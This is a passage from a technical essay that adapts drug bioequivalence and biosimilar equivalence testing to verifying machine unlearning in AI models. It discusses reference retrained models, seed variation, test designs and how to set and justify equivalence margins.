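Because the criterion combines the difference in means with the difference in variability, a generic that is less variable than the reference can differ more in its mean and still pass. Its mean can be up to 18% higher than the reference's if it is half as variable, compared with 16% if it is equally variable. A developer who applies such a criterion to a population of trained models should also report the two differences separately, since users may care more about the average than about the spread.

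### More than one reference

A manufacturer that wants to sell the same generic in Europe and the United States may need to match two originals, one from each market. ICH permits a single crossover study with both. The manufacturer analyzes each comparison separately, leaving out the data on the other original, and does not correct for making two comparisons. Each regulator bases its decision only on the comparison with its own market's original, so the second comparison gives the manufacturer no additional chance of approval in either market. The generic can pass against one original and fail against the other, and the manufacturer must report both results.

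ICH warns that a correction for multiple tests may be necessary if a manufacturer tests several formulations and needs only one of them to pass.

### Products too complex for two numbers

Many newer drugs are proteins, such as antibodies, that manufacturers produce in living cells. Cells do not make perfectly uniform molecules, and even the original drug varies from one production lot to the next. The maker of a copy, called a biosimilar, therefore cannot assume that its active ingredient is the same as the original's. It must compare many quality attributes, including the protein's structure, the sugars attached to it, its impurities and how strongly it binds to its target.

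In September 2017 the FDA issued a draft guidance that proposed a statistical system for comparing a biosimilar with the original drug. It sorted the attributes to be compared into three tiers by their risk to patients. For the riskiest, manufacturers would test whether the two products' means were equivalent, with a margin of 1.5 times the standard deviation of the original's lots. For the middle tier, they would check whether most of the biosimilar's lots fell within a range based on the original. For the lowest tier, they would compare the data by eye.

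The FDA withdrew the draft on June 21, 2018. Mezher (2018), in *FDA Withdraws Guidance on Biosimilar Analytical Studies*, attributes the decision to industry concerns. Comments on the draft dealt with the statistical methods and how many lots of the original a manufacturer should sample, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Withdraws Draft Guidance on Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity*. Sarfaraz Niazi, an adjunct professor at the University of Illinois, had also filed a petition questioning the clinical relevance of the proposed tests. BioSpace's *FDA Withdraws its Pivotal Biosimilar Products Testing Guideline* gives the petition prominence but tells the story from Niazi's side.

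Having few lots made equivalence hard to demonstrate. With ten lots of each product and a margin of 1.5 standard deviations, a biosimilar whose mean exactly equals the original's passes the equivalence test about 89% of the time. With six lots of each, it passes only about 56% of the time. Adding lots is harder than asking a language model another thousand questions, which is usually possible, because each lot of a biological drug requires its own production run.

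The FDA issued a new draft in 2019 and the final version, *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars*, in September 2025. Manufacturers still rank attributes by risk, and they rank an attribute higher if nobody knows how much it matters. They may propose an equivalence test, but the FDA now describes a simpler method, the quality range. The manufacturer measures at least ten lots of the original, bought over time so that their expiration dates span several years, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the results. The range usually extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean, or less for some high-risk attributes. The result supports similarity if enough of the biosimilar's lots, for example 90%, fall within the range. The FDA recommends testing at least six to ten biosimilar lots.

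This method is much more lenient than the equivalence test it replaced. Consider a biosimilar that is as variable as the original but whose mean is off by 1.5 standard deviations, exactly the old margin. The equivalence test would have passed it at most 5% of the time. Yet 93% of its lots fall within three standard deviations of the original's mean, so if the manufacturer tests ten lots, at least nine will fall inside about 86% of the time. (This assumes that the manufacturer has estimated the original's mean and standard deviation accurately.)

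The FDA relies on judgment to catch such cases. If the biosimilar's lots cluster toward one side of the range, the manufacturer may have to justify the difference. But missing the criterion for one attribute does not rule out approval, because the agency weighs all the analytical evidence together. Reviewers can consider how attributes interact, which a fixed rule would miss, but nobody can state the probability that the process as a whole will wrongly find two products equivalent.

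As with scaled limits, a more variable reference makes the test easier to pass. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to account for every lot of the original they acquired and to justify leaving any out of a particular analysis. It generally excludes expired lots, which could make the original look more variable than it is.

The FDA has moved away from using clinical trials to settle remaining doubt about equivalence, even though they measure what patients care about. Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025) describes an October 2025 draft in which the FDA explained that trials comparing efficacy are generally less sensitive than laboratory comparisons. Recovery depends on much besides the drug, so a trial can easily find no difference between two products that laboratory tests can distinguish. According to RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar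 PK study*, laboratory comparisons, blood-level data and a check for immune reactions may in certain cases be enough without such a trial.

### Why the method works for generic drugs

A bioequivalence study can rely on two endpoints because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, in the same dose. Once the drug is in the blood, it no longer matters which tablet it came from. If the amount and timing match, the effects on the patient should match too, including effects that nobody measured. Where this reasoning fails, as with many inhaled drugs and skin creams, the FDA asks for different evidence. By March 2026 it had published 2,407 guidances for individual products, 61% of which recommended a study of blood levels in people.

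A language model's behavior does not depend on any benchmark score in the way that a drug's effects depend on its concentration in the blood. Two models can therefore answer the same share of exam questions correctly and behave differently on everything else.

The manufacturer runs and pays for the bioequivalence study, so the data come from an interested party. But the FDA decides which product serves as the reference and which limits apply, and it usually recommends the endpoints before the study begins. It also receives each subject's measurements from the studies that the application relies on, so it can repeat the analysis. For other studies, including failed ones, ICH considers a synopsis sufficient, but the applicant should supply the full report on request. The FDA can also revise a product's equivalence rating after approval if it finds problems with bioequivalence, according to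 RAPS's *Therapeutic equivalence FDA finalizes guidance on TE evaluations*. By contrast, an AI developer who claims that two models match often chooses the endpoints and margin, runs the test and decides whether to publish the result.

The method also needs a reference that other people can obtain. A generic manufacturer buys the original on the market, records the lot number and keeps samples of both products for five years so a skeptic can retest them. Each new generic is compared with the same designated reference rather than the most recently approved copy, which keeps small differences from adding up. A developer who compresses or updates a model can preserve the original and give an outside tester access to it, but for an unlearned model someone has to build the reference first.

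## Choosing and building the reference model

A developer who claims that a model has unlearned some data needs to compare it with a model trained without that data. Retraining can produce many different models, because the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that agreement on a single score does not establish that unlearning produces the same population of models as retraining.

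### How much retrained models differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the seed matters for small language models. It compared models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models at each size that differed only in their seeds. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. At the end of training, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

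On four-option questions, two models that choose each option equally often agree 25% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means they agree on 25 + 0.5 × 75 = 62.5% of the questions, so they can have the same accuracy and still answer more than a third of the questions differently. If a test requires an unlearned model to reproduce a retrained model's answers, a second retrained model would fail it.

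Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in training loss. A tester who used one of them as the only reference could fail a perfectly unlearned model.

Asking more questions does not solve this problem. Suppose the true accuracies of retrained models and of unlearned models each vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between one model of each kind then has a standard error of at least √2 ≈ 1.4 points, however many questions are asked. With k models of each kind, the minimum standard error is √(2/k) points. Reaching 0.6 points, which gave 91% power for a 2-point margin in the earlier example, takes six models of each kind, and somewhat more in practice because the tester must estimate the variation from so few models. A developer who cares only about the one model she will release can treat its accuracy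 as fixed. The minimum then falls to √(1/k), so three retrained models are enough, but the result applies only to that model and not to the unlearning method.

### Properly retrained models that fail the test

The training recipe matters as well as the seed. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call the choice of reference distribution "somewhat arbitrary". They argue that any distribution of useful models would do, as long as it does not depend on the forget set. For example, a developer could use a different training algorithm or combine several models into one.

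A developer has less freedom over what the reference model knows. A method designed to keep a capability that came from the forget set may be useful, but according to *Position* it isn't unlearning. So a developer who wants to remove dangerous virology and keep everything else has to define the reference by the documents she would have left out of training, not by the capabilities she wants the model to have.

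Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, showed the effect of allowing only one recipe in a test. They trained a small image classifier, with two convolutional and two dense layers, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of labeled photographs. Training took ten passes through the data in batches of 128 images. The forget set was ten randomly chosen images. They produced 5,000 models by each of several methods, including retraining, and split each method's models into ten groups of 500 to run every test ten times.

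A two-sample test asks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Here each observation was a model, represented by ten numbers. The researchers compared models retrained with the original recipe against four kinds of unlearned models:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set.
- Pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening weakens weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.
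- The random-label method trains on the forget images with random labels, then fine-tunes on the retain set.

They also tested two kinds of models that had never seen the forget set. One kind was trained for five passes instead of ten, and the other in batches of 256. The table gives the share of tests that rejected each method. The two-sample columns use the hockey-stick divergence, which is zero if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one distribution as under the other. Setting ε to 0 requires identical distributions, and setting it to 0.1 allows a factor of up to about 1.11.

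| Method | Two-sample, ε = 0 | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, half the passes | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0, the test rejected everything, including the properly retrained models. Two of the three other statistics the researchers tried did the same, including one based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions. Even at ε = 0.1, which allows some difference, the test rejected both kinds of retrained model more often than it rejected models modified by pruning, dampening or random labels.

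Ribero and colleagues attribute the problem to the hypothesis, not the tests, which correctly detected that the distributions differ. Matching one training recipe is not the same as having forgotten the data. They suggest it would be better to test whether the unlearned models match some set of models retrained on the retain set by any procedure, but nobody has a practical way to do this. The new hypothesis would also need a restriction, because "any procedure" includes stopping before the first training step. Georgiev and colleagues therefore require the reference models to be useful.

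Until such a test exists, a developer can name the training recipe before testing. The natural choice is the original model's recipe with only the forget set removed. She can also use another reasonable recipe to retrain a few models without the forget set. If those fail her test too, the test is measuring training choices unrelated to the forget set.

### Closer to the retrained or the original model

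Ribero and colleagues' own remedy is a three-sample test, which brings in the original model as well. It asks whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. Let D_r be the estimated squared distance, measured with MMD, from the unlearned models to the retrained ones, and D_o the distance to the original ones. Let s be the standard error of D_o − D_r. The test statistic is

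z = (D_o − D_r) / s.

The null hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones. The test rejects it if z is −1.645 or lower, and its p-value is Φ(z), the standard normal probability below z.

The test accepted both kinds of retrained model every time (last column of the table). Of the unlearning methods, only random labels passed. With ten repetitions, an observed rejection rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, and an observed rate of 100% with a true rate as low as 69%. In a summary for a wider audience, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) cautions that the results should not be used to rank the unlearning methods, because the researchers used simplified versions of them.

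The null hypothesis is effectively that unlearning worked, so passing again means only that the test failed to reject it. Suppose D_o − D_r is 0.004 and s is also 0.004. Then z is 1 and the p-value is 0.84, so the unlearned models pass comfortably. But the observed difference is only one standard error, so they could easily be closer to the original. As with an ordinary significance test, less data makes it easier to pass.

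Reversing the test takes no new data. The null hypothesis becomes that the unlearned models are at least as close to the original models as to the retrained ones, and the tester rejects it if z is 1.645 or higher. The new p-value is 1 − Φ(z), which is 1 minus the old p-value. In the example it is 0.16, so the developer has not shown that unlearning worked. With 16 times as many models, s would fall to 0.001, and the same difference would give a z of 4 and a p-value of 0.00003. Ribero and colleagues report rejection rates rather than p-values, so a reader cannot tell whether the random-label method would have passed the reversed test.

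Even a model that passes the reversed test can be far from the retrained model. Suppose the models lie on a line, with the original at 0 and the retrained model at 1. An unlearned model at 0.51 is closer to the retrained model than to the original, although it has moved barely half the distance between them. A model at 10 is also closer to the retrained model, although it has gone far past it. A stricter test could require D_r < c × D_o, with c fixed in advance. If c is 1/9, only models between 0.75 and 1.5 on the line qualify. The test statistic is then (c × D_o − D_r) divided by the standard error of that difference.

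The three-sample test also needs many models of all three kinds if the claim is about distributions of models. For a large language model, a tester would have to compare output samples from one model of each kind instead, so her conclusion would cover only those three models.

### The same data in a different order

Developers usually train large language models in stages, such as general text first, then instructions, then safety. Yu and colleagues asked whether one unlearning method can make models with different training histories equivalent to the same retrained model. They count an unlearned model as equivalent to the retrained one if the average squared distance between their predictions is at most a tolerance τ.

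Local methods use only gradients computed on the forget set. They are popular because the computation they need does not grow with the size of the retain set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set.

Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than data points. Two models train on datasets A and B, one in the order A, B and the other in the order B, A. At each stage, a model fits the current data while staying close to its previous weights, so the two end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent. If X holds the inputs of those examples, y the correct outputs, θ the weights and η the step size, each step is

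θ ← θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels y. The difference Δ between their weights therefore follows

Δ ← (I + (2η/k) XᵀX) Δ.

The difference stays the same in directions that the forget examples do not affect. In every other direction, each step multiplies it by 1 + λ, where λ is a positive number that depends on the direction. If λ is 0.1, 25 steps multiply the difference by 11 and its square by 117. Yu and colleagues prove that the initial difference almost certainly has some component in the directions where it grows, and that this component will show up on a large enough test set. The squared distance between the two models' predictions therefore eventually grows exponentially.

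If two models are each within a squared distance τ of the same reference, the squared distance between them is at most 4τ, by the triangle inequality. If it exceeds 4τ, at least one of them has failed. Using a separate retrained model as the reference for each history would only delay this failure, because the distance between two fixed references does not grow.

The theorem is less surprising for long runs than it may seem. Gradient ascent on a squared error pushes even a single model's predictions away without limit, so every model eventually diverges from its reference. Yu and colleagues ran experiments to test whether different training histories already make a difference in the first few steps, which is what matters in practice.

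Researchers fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instructions, the fictitious authors from TOFU, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three stages in the same order but put the refusal stage first, second, third or last, which produced 20 models. They then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals from each model, which produced 60 unlearned models.

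The order mattered a great deal. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned refusals last. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy after gradient ascent also varied between orders, by 24 and 28 percentage points.

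A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer also suppressed another. The researchers taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters a refusal and two phrasings of an unsafe answer for each of 40 prompts, using each of the six possible orders to produce six models. They then unlearned one of the phrasings. The other phrasing also became less likely than the refusal only in the two models that had learned the targeted phrasing first. A tester who checked only the targeted phrasing would have missed this difference.

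These experiments show that models with different histories diverge, but Yu and colleagues did not set out to measure how far any of them is from a retrained model. In their large comparison, they repeated the main experiment with four seeds for only one model, the smaller Qwen. The uncertainty was small at first but grew as unlearning continued, so some of the variation between orders in the other models may be due to chance.

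The result also covers only local methods. It does not apply to methods that use the retain set, change the original training to make later removal easier, or have a mathematical guarantee based on stronger access to the model or data. The theorem therefore supports Ribero's statement about local algorithms, but not the broader claim earlier in the same summary that a model can never perfectly forget without retracing its training.

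A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even if both were trained on the same data. A developer who relies on a local method has to test the model she intends to release, and compare it with a reference that went through the training stages in the same order.

### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Retraining takes much less compute if the forget set appeared late. If it first appeared three quarters of the way through training and the developer saved a checkpoint just before, she can repeat the last quarter without the forget set and get a true retrained model for a quarter of the compute. The savings are much larger for data that appeared only in fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues put a 14-billion-parameter model through all four of their stages in about a day on four H100 GPUs.

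A match with such a model supports the full claim only if no copy of the data appeared before the checkpoint. Even then, a developer who restarts from the same checkpoint several times will see less variation than full retraining would produce. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, mention an unlearning method that rewinds in a similar way and comes with guarantees. They consider it demanding in storage or computation, because the developer must either store complete earlier states of the model or reconstruct them.

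Using the old checkpoint without repeating the later training is a weaker option, because the checkpoint lacks everything the model learned afterwards as well as the forget set. For example, the base model in the TOFU benchmark failed the comparison with a retrained model on 200 answers. Such a checkpoint can show roughly how a model handles facts it has never encountered, if the later data do not teach those facts, but it cannot support a claim about the model's general behavior.

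### Planted and held-out data

Researchers can also create the reference in advance by training two models, one with extra text and one without. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of the "perturbed" models, and trained the "standard" models on the same corpus without them. The added text made up at most 0.08% of the corpus. They chose at random whether each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The project took 200,000 GPU hours.

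The unlearning test applied three methods to the largest perturbed model, each meant to remove half of the items that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. None succeeded, because although all three moved the model toward the standard one on the targeted items, they also damaged its performance on the items it should have kept.

Neither existing model is quite the right reference here, because the standard model was trained on neither half and the perturbed model was trained on both. Wei and colleagues therefore used the standard model's score as the target for the items to forget and the perturbed model's score as the target for everything else. This assumes that learning one half did not affect the other. They found little interference between books, biographies and test questions, but those are different kinds of text, whereas both halves here are the same kind.

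With paired models, a researcher can determine whether a method reaches its target in models of this kind. The result may not hold for a developer's own model, which has a different history. With only one model for each combination of size, corpus and data, the researcher also can't tell how much the results depend on the random seed.

The random draw also allows a comparison within a single model, which takes less compute. Items that appeared zero times are otherwise like those that appeared 256 times, so the model's score on them estimates how it would score on the forgotten items if it had never seen them. A developer could make the same comparison by creating a set of records, planting a random half in the training data and holding back the rest. The result would apply to the planted records, and to real data only to the extent that it resembles them.

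Mavrothalassitis and colleagues state the underlying principle for forget sets drawn at random from the training data. If the forget set has n items, the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new data by at least g is at most

2 × exp(−2ng²).

With 1,000 items, the probability of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Held-out questions can therefore substitute for the missing model on this one endpoint. This does not hold for one person's records or all documents on a topic, because they are not a random sample.

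Maximizing error on the forget set is a mistake because a retrained model may get most of those items right, having learned the same patterns elsewhere. Suppose retrained models have a 10% error rate on the forget set, and a developer raises her model's rate to 50%. By the argument in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, some outcome must then be at least five times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that in a simple logistic regression, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the remaining data can leave a model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

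### Models trained on filtered data

If the goal is to remove a subject rather than particular records, a natural reference is a model trained on data without that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out text related to biological threats for some models but not others. They suggest using the models to study unlearning.

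The filter removed harmless text as well as dangerous text. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For the final phase, they also tried a weaker filter, which used a trained classifier to review the flagged documents. It kept almost half of them and removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

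A match with a model trained on filtered data supports the claim that the unlearned model behaves like one trained under that particular filter. Mismatches are harder to interpret. If the unlearned model knows more general biology than the filtered one, it may have kept harmless knowledge that the filter removed by accident. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by defining the forget set as everything the filter removes, but then the unlearning method must also remove the influence of the harmless documents in that set.

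### Predictions and small models

Georgiev and colleagues predict the reference model's outputs instead of building the model. They estimate how much each training example contributes to the model's output on a given input, then add up the contributions of the examples in the retain set. Fitting these estimates can require training many models on random subsets of the data. In their experiments with image classifiers, fine-tuning a model to match the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as using the outputs of real retrained models.

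A tester could use such predictions as her reference, but a match would be only as trustworthy as the predictions, so she would need at least a few real retrained models to check them. If the developer also fine-tuned the model on those predictions to make it unlearn, as Georgiev and colleagues do, comparing the unlearned model with the same predictions would mostly show that the fine-tuning worked. Likewise, a developer who picks the best of many unlearning runs by comparing them with certain retrained models should use different retrained models for the final test.

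A developer who cannot retrain a large model can try the whole procedure on a small one. She can train the small model with and without the forget set, using several seeds, then check whether her method passes the test and whether the test rejects the original model. This takes little compute and can expose a bad method or an insensitive test. It also gives a first estimate of run-to-run variation.

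It does not provide reference scores for the large model. Wei and colleagues found that their models with 8 billion parameters memorized planted text after fewer repetitions than those with 1 billion, so a small model may have less to forget. They also found that text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace in their 1-billion-parameter models by the end. An original model with no trace of the text could pass a test of forgetting without any unlearning, so the tester should run the original large model through her test before crediting the unlearning method.

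## Setting the equivalence margin

The worked examples so far used a margin of 2 percentage points without justifying it. The test limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%, but equivalence here means only that the difference is smaller than the margin, so a developer who picks a wide enough margin can call almost any two models equivalent. If the margin is very narrow, a model that truly matches will usually fail unless the test is very large. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe both problems and note that the people concerned seldom agree on the smallest difference that matters.

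A developer can base the margin on the harm a difference would cause, the size of the effect she wants to undo, or the variation between training runs. She can also adopt a conventional figure.

### One endpoint, three margins

Suppose a company has made its model unlearn a set of customer records. The endpoint is the share of questions about those customers that the model answers correctly. The original model answers 60% correctly. Models retrained without the records average 20%, since some answers are easy to guess. The standard deviation between retraining runs is 2 percentage points.

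The most direct way to set the margin is to decide how much harm is tolerable. If users ask 50,000 such questions a month, each extra percentage point of accuracy means 500 more correct answers about people whose data the company promised to remove. If the company can tolerate at most 500 more a month, the margin is 1 point.

The great advantage of such a margin is that an outsider can dispute it on its merits. But developers rarely know how many such questions users ask or how much damage a correct answer does, and if use doubles, the margin should halve. The harm can also depend on whether the score is too high or too low. A score of 17% discloses nothing extra, but a model that is conspicuously bad at guessing about certain people may reveal whose records the company deleted. The company might therefore set limits of −3 and +1 percentage points. These units are at least easy to relate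 to harm, unlike a kernel distance or the ε of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability.

The company could instead set the margin at a fraction of the effect that unlearning is meant to undo. The gap between the original and retrained models is 40 points, so a margin of a tenth would be 4 points. This method requires only test scores, and it ensures that the original model lies far outside the margin. But the more the original memorized, the more the unlearned model may keep. The company also has to defend the choice of a tenth, and since the gap is an estimate, a cautious tester would calculate the margin from the lower end of its confidence interval.

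The margin must be well below the size of the effect at issue. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked why language models fail at puzzles that require tracking many exact steps. One possible explanation is that the models prefer to reason too briefly. Guo and colleagues decided that training on solutions of the right length would have to raise accuracy by at least 5 points to support this explanation. They then tested whether a prompt encouraging longer reasoning changed accuracy by less than the same 5 points, and found gains of only 0.6 to 1.2 points, within the margin. They acknowledge that the margin equals the effect at issue, so the test leaves room for an effect close to that size. Qwen-2.5-7B gained only 3.6 points even when the prompt stated the exact number of steps needed, so encouragement could have produced that entire gain and still have counted as making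 no difference. Guo and colleagues call the equivalence result suggestive because they had only three runs per condition.

A third option is to base the margin on training noise, much as drug regulators allow wider limits for highly variable drugs. If the standard deviation between training runs is 2 points, the FDA's multiplier of 0.893 gives a margin of 1.8 points. The argument for this is that a company that had never used the records would have released just one of the many models it could have trained without them, so users could have seen a difference this large by chance.

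The analogy with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a patient takes a variable drug many times and already tolerates the variation between doses. Users of a model usually deal with a single training run, so the variation between runs is little evidence of which differences they would tolerate. The multiplier also came from clinical judgment about drugs, which is no particular reason to use the same value for models.

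| Basis | Margin (points) | Extra correct answers per month at the margin | Retrained models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.0 | 500 | 35 |
| Training noise | 1.8 | 900 | 11 |
| A tenth of the effect | 4.0 | 2,000 | 3 |

The last column shows the minimum number of retrained models needed for 80% power when the released model exactly matches the retrained average. These minimums are calculated for unlimited questions and a known standard deviation, so real tests need more. The strictest margin requires more than ten times as many retrained models as the most lenient, which gives the company a strong reason to prefer the lenient one. If the company can afford only three retrained models, it should still state the 1-point margin and acknowledge that three are too few to show equivalence within it.

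### How noisy training buys a lax margin

With a scaled margin, a noisier recipe doesn't require more retrained models. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of retrained models, the standard error is σ/√k and the scaled margin is 0.893σ. Power depends on the margin divided by the standard error. That ratio is 0.893√k, which doesn't depend on σ, so eleven retrained models are enough at any noise level. If σ were 6 points instead of 2, the scaled margin would grow to 5.4 points, and the company would still need only eleven. With a fixed margin of 1 point, the same increase in σ would raise the number needed from 35 to over 300.

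Small design choices can greatly change the noise between seeds. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained language models that send each piece of text to a few of many small subnetworks. They compared five ways of choosing the subnetworks, using three seeds for each, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.25 for one design and 0.03 for another, though their average perplexities differed by only 0.44. A scaled margin would be 0.22 with the first design as the reference and 0.03 with the second. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the noise. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.25 is compatible with true values from about 0.13 to 1.6.

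Ternovtsii and Bilak instead used a fixed margin of 0.03 units of cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on validation data, or about 1 point of perplexity. All ten pairs of designs passed, including six with small but detectable differences. The two designs above would have failed under either scaled margin. To check that the margin was not so wide that everything would pass, they included a conventional design as a negative control. Its loss was 0.033 below that of the best of the five designs, just outside the margin. It would probably have passed with a margin of 0.05.

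A single bad run can also inflate a scaled margin. Suppose nine retrained models average 20% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a tenth scores 30% because its training went wrong. The standard deviation of all ten is 3.3 points, and the margin rises from 0.9 to 2.9 points. The rule for excluding failed runs therefore has to be set before anyone sees the scores.

For drugs, the FDA's cap on the observed ratio limits this problem. A model tester could likewise cap the observed difference at, say, 2 points. Take a recipe with σ at 6 points and 40 retrained models, and an unlearned model that is truly 3 points off. It passes the scaled test about 80% of the time, but only about 15% of the time with the cap. (This treats σ as known and ignores noise from the choice of questions.)

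However, the cap is less strict than a margin of the same size. A model that is truly 2 points off will pass the cap about half the time, whereas it would pass a test with a 2-point margin only 5% of the time. If 2 points is the most the company can accept, it should cap the margin itself, using 0.893σ or 2 points, whichever is smaller. Once σ exceeds 2.2 points, the margin stops growing, so noise in the recipe again makes the test harder for the developer to pass.

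### Margins by convention

A conventional margin has two advantages: it avoids arguments over which margin to use, and nobody has chosen it to suit the data at hand. The 80 to 125% range for generic drugs has both, but regulators chose it for a particular kind of endpoint. Machine-learning papers often use round numbers as margins on scales where the same number can mean very different things.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers matched expert references. Eight of the models deviated from the references by 77.6 to 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight models were equivalent under a 5-point margin declared in advance, and 24 were equivalent under a 3-point margin. The four pairs that failed involved the models with the most extreme scores. The eight scores span only 2.9 points,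 so the 5-point margin was wider than any difference between them. Either count is of little use to a reader who cares about differences of 2 points.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) justifies its margin more carefully. The study tested whether the standard scoring procedure gives different scores when a document mixes passages from several translation systems. Raters could spot the difference when asked directly, picking the consistent passage in 87.3% of trials. The researchers set the margin for the scores in advance at 3 points on a 100-point scale, arguing that this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. They also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points. The observed difference was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval reaching 2.05, which is within the 3-point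 margin, so the procedure gave equivalent scores.

Both reasons concern the spread of the scores rather than the consequences of a difference. Noisier raters would have justified a wider margin, just as noisier training does under scaling. The nine systems' average human scores span about 12 points, so 3 points is about a quarter of the gap between the worst and best systems.

Kim and colleagues' margins for automatic metrics are harder to defend. They used 0.05 for metrics that run from 0 to 1. On one such metric, COMETKiwi, the best and worst of the nine systems differ by only 0.056, so the margin covers nearly the whole range of quality in the study. The paper reports a 90% interval of −0.006 to 0.007, which lets readers see that the result would have held with a margin seven times smaller.

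### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of half a percentage point is trivial when the reference model does something 50% of the time. But if the reference model gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of prompts, the modified model could give almost six times as many and still pass. For rare outputs, a tester can set a relative margin, such as requiring the ratio of the two rates to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

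The two kinds of margin require very different amounts of data. The table gives the approximate number of prompts per model needed for 80% power when the true rates are equal.

| Reference rate | Margin of 0.5 points | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 171,000 | 340 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 344,000 |

At a rate of 50%, the relative margin is too lax, since it would accept anything from 40 to 62.5%. The absolute margin is a bigger problem at a rate of 0.1%, because each model would produce fewer than one dangerous answer on average in 700 prompts, and the pair could pass without the tester ever seeing one. Showing that the ratio of the two models' rates is close to 1 requires about 340 dangerous answers from each model.

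The same problem has come up in drug trials. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a proposed replacement for the blood thinner warfarin. The margin allowed 2 percentage points more strokes and other clots. If 2% of patients on warfarin had such an event, the new drug could have nearly doubled the rate and stayed within the margin. Both trials met their goal, but an FDA advisory committee judged the margin too generous, even though it had been declared in advance. The FDA refused approval, partly because of the margin and partly because of concern about liver damage.

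A relative margin doesn't work when the reference never produces the output, because the ratio is undefined. The tester therefore needs a minimum absolute margin as well. She must also say what the margin is relative to, since a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% reduces correct answers by about 2% but doubles errors.

A relative margin on a total can hide a change in its rarest part. Kim and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.5 translation errors per passage, about a fifth of the usual 2.3, of which only about 0.55 were major. Major errors could therefore have nearly doubled while the total stayed within the margin, though in their data the number of major errors hardly changed.

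### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Suppose the company from the first example observes a difference of 2.1 points with a standard error of 0.6. The 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.1, so the model fails at a margin of 1 point. If the company then sets the margin at 3.5 points, the model passes. The company could make any result pass this way, because it can always choose a margin large enough to contain the interval.

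Campbell and Gustafson call this the pathological case. The procedure declares equivalence every time, even when the true difference is large, so the stated 5% error rate no longer applies. In their simulations, the error rate is 5% only if the margin is independent of the data. Partial dependence, as when a developer looks at early results before choosing a margin, still inflates the error rate, but by less.

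A late choice of margin can be harmless if the data could not have influenced it. Campbell and Gustafson give the example of an inhaled insulin whose trial failed to show that it was better than its comparator. The manufacturer had specified no margin for showing that it was not worse. The FDA's reviewer applied the existing standard margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper confidence limit was 0.3, within that margin. AI developers have few such standards.

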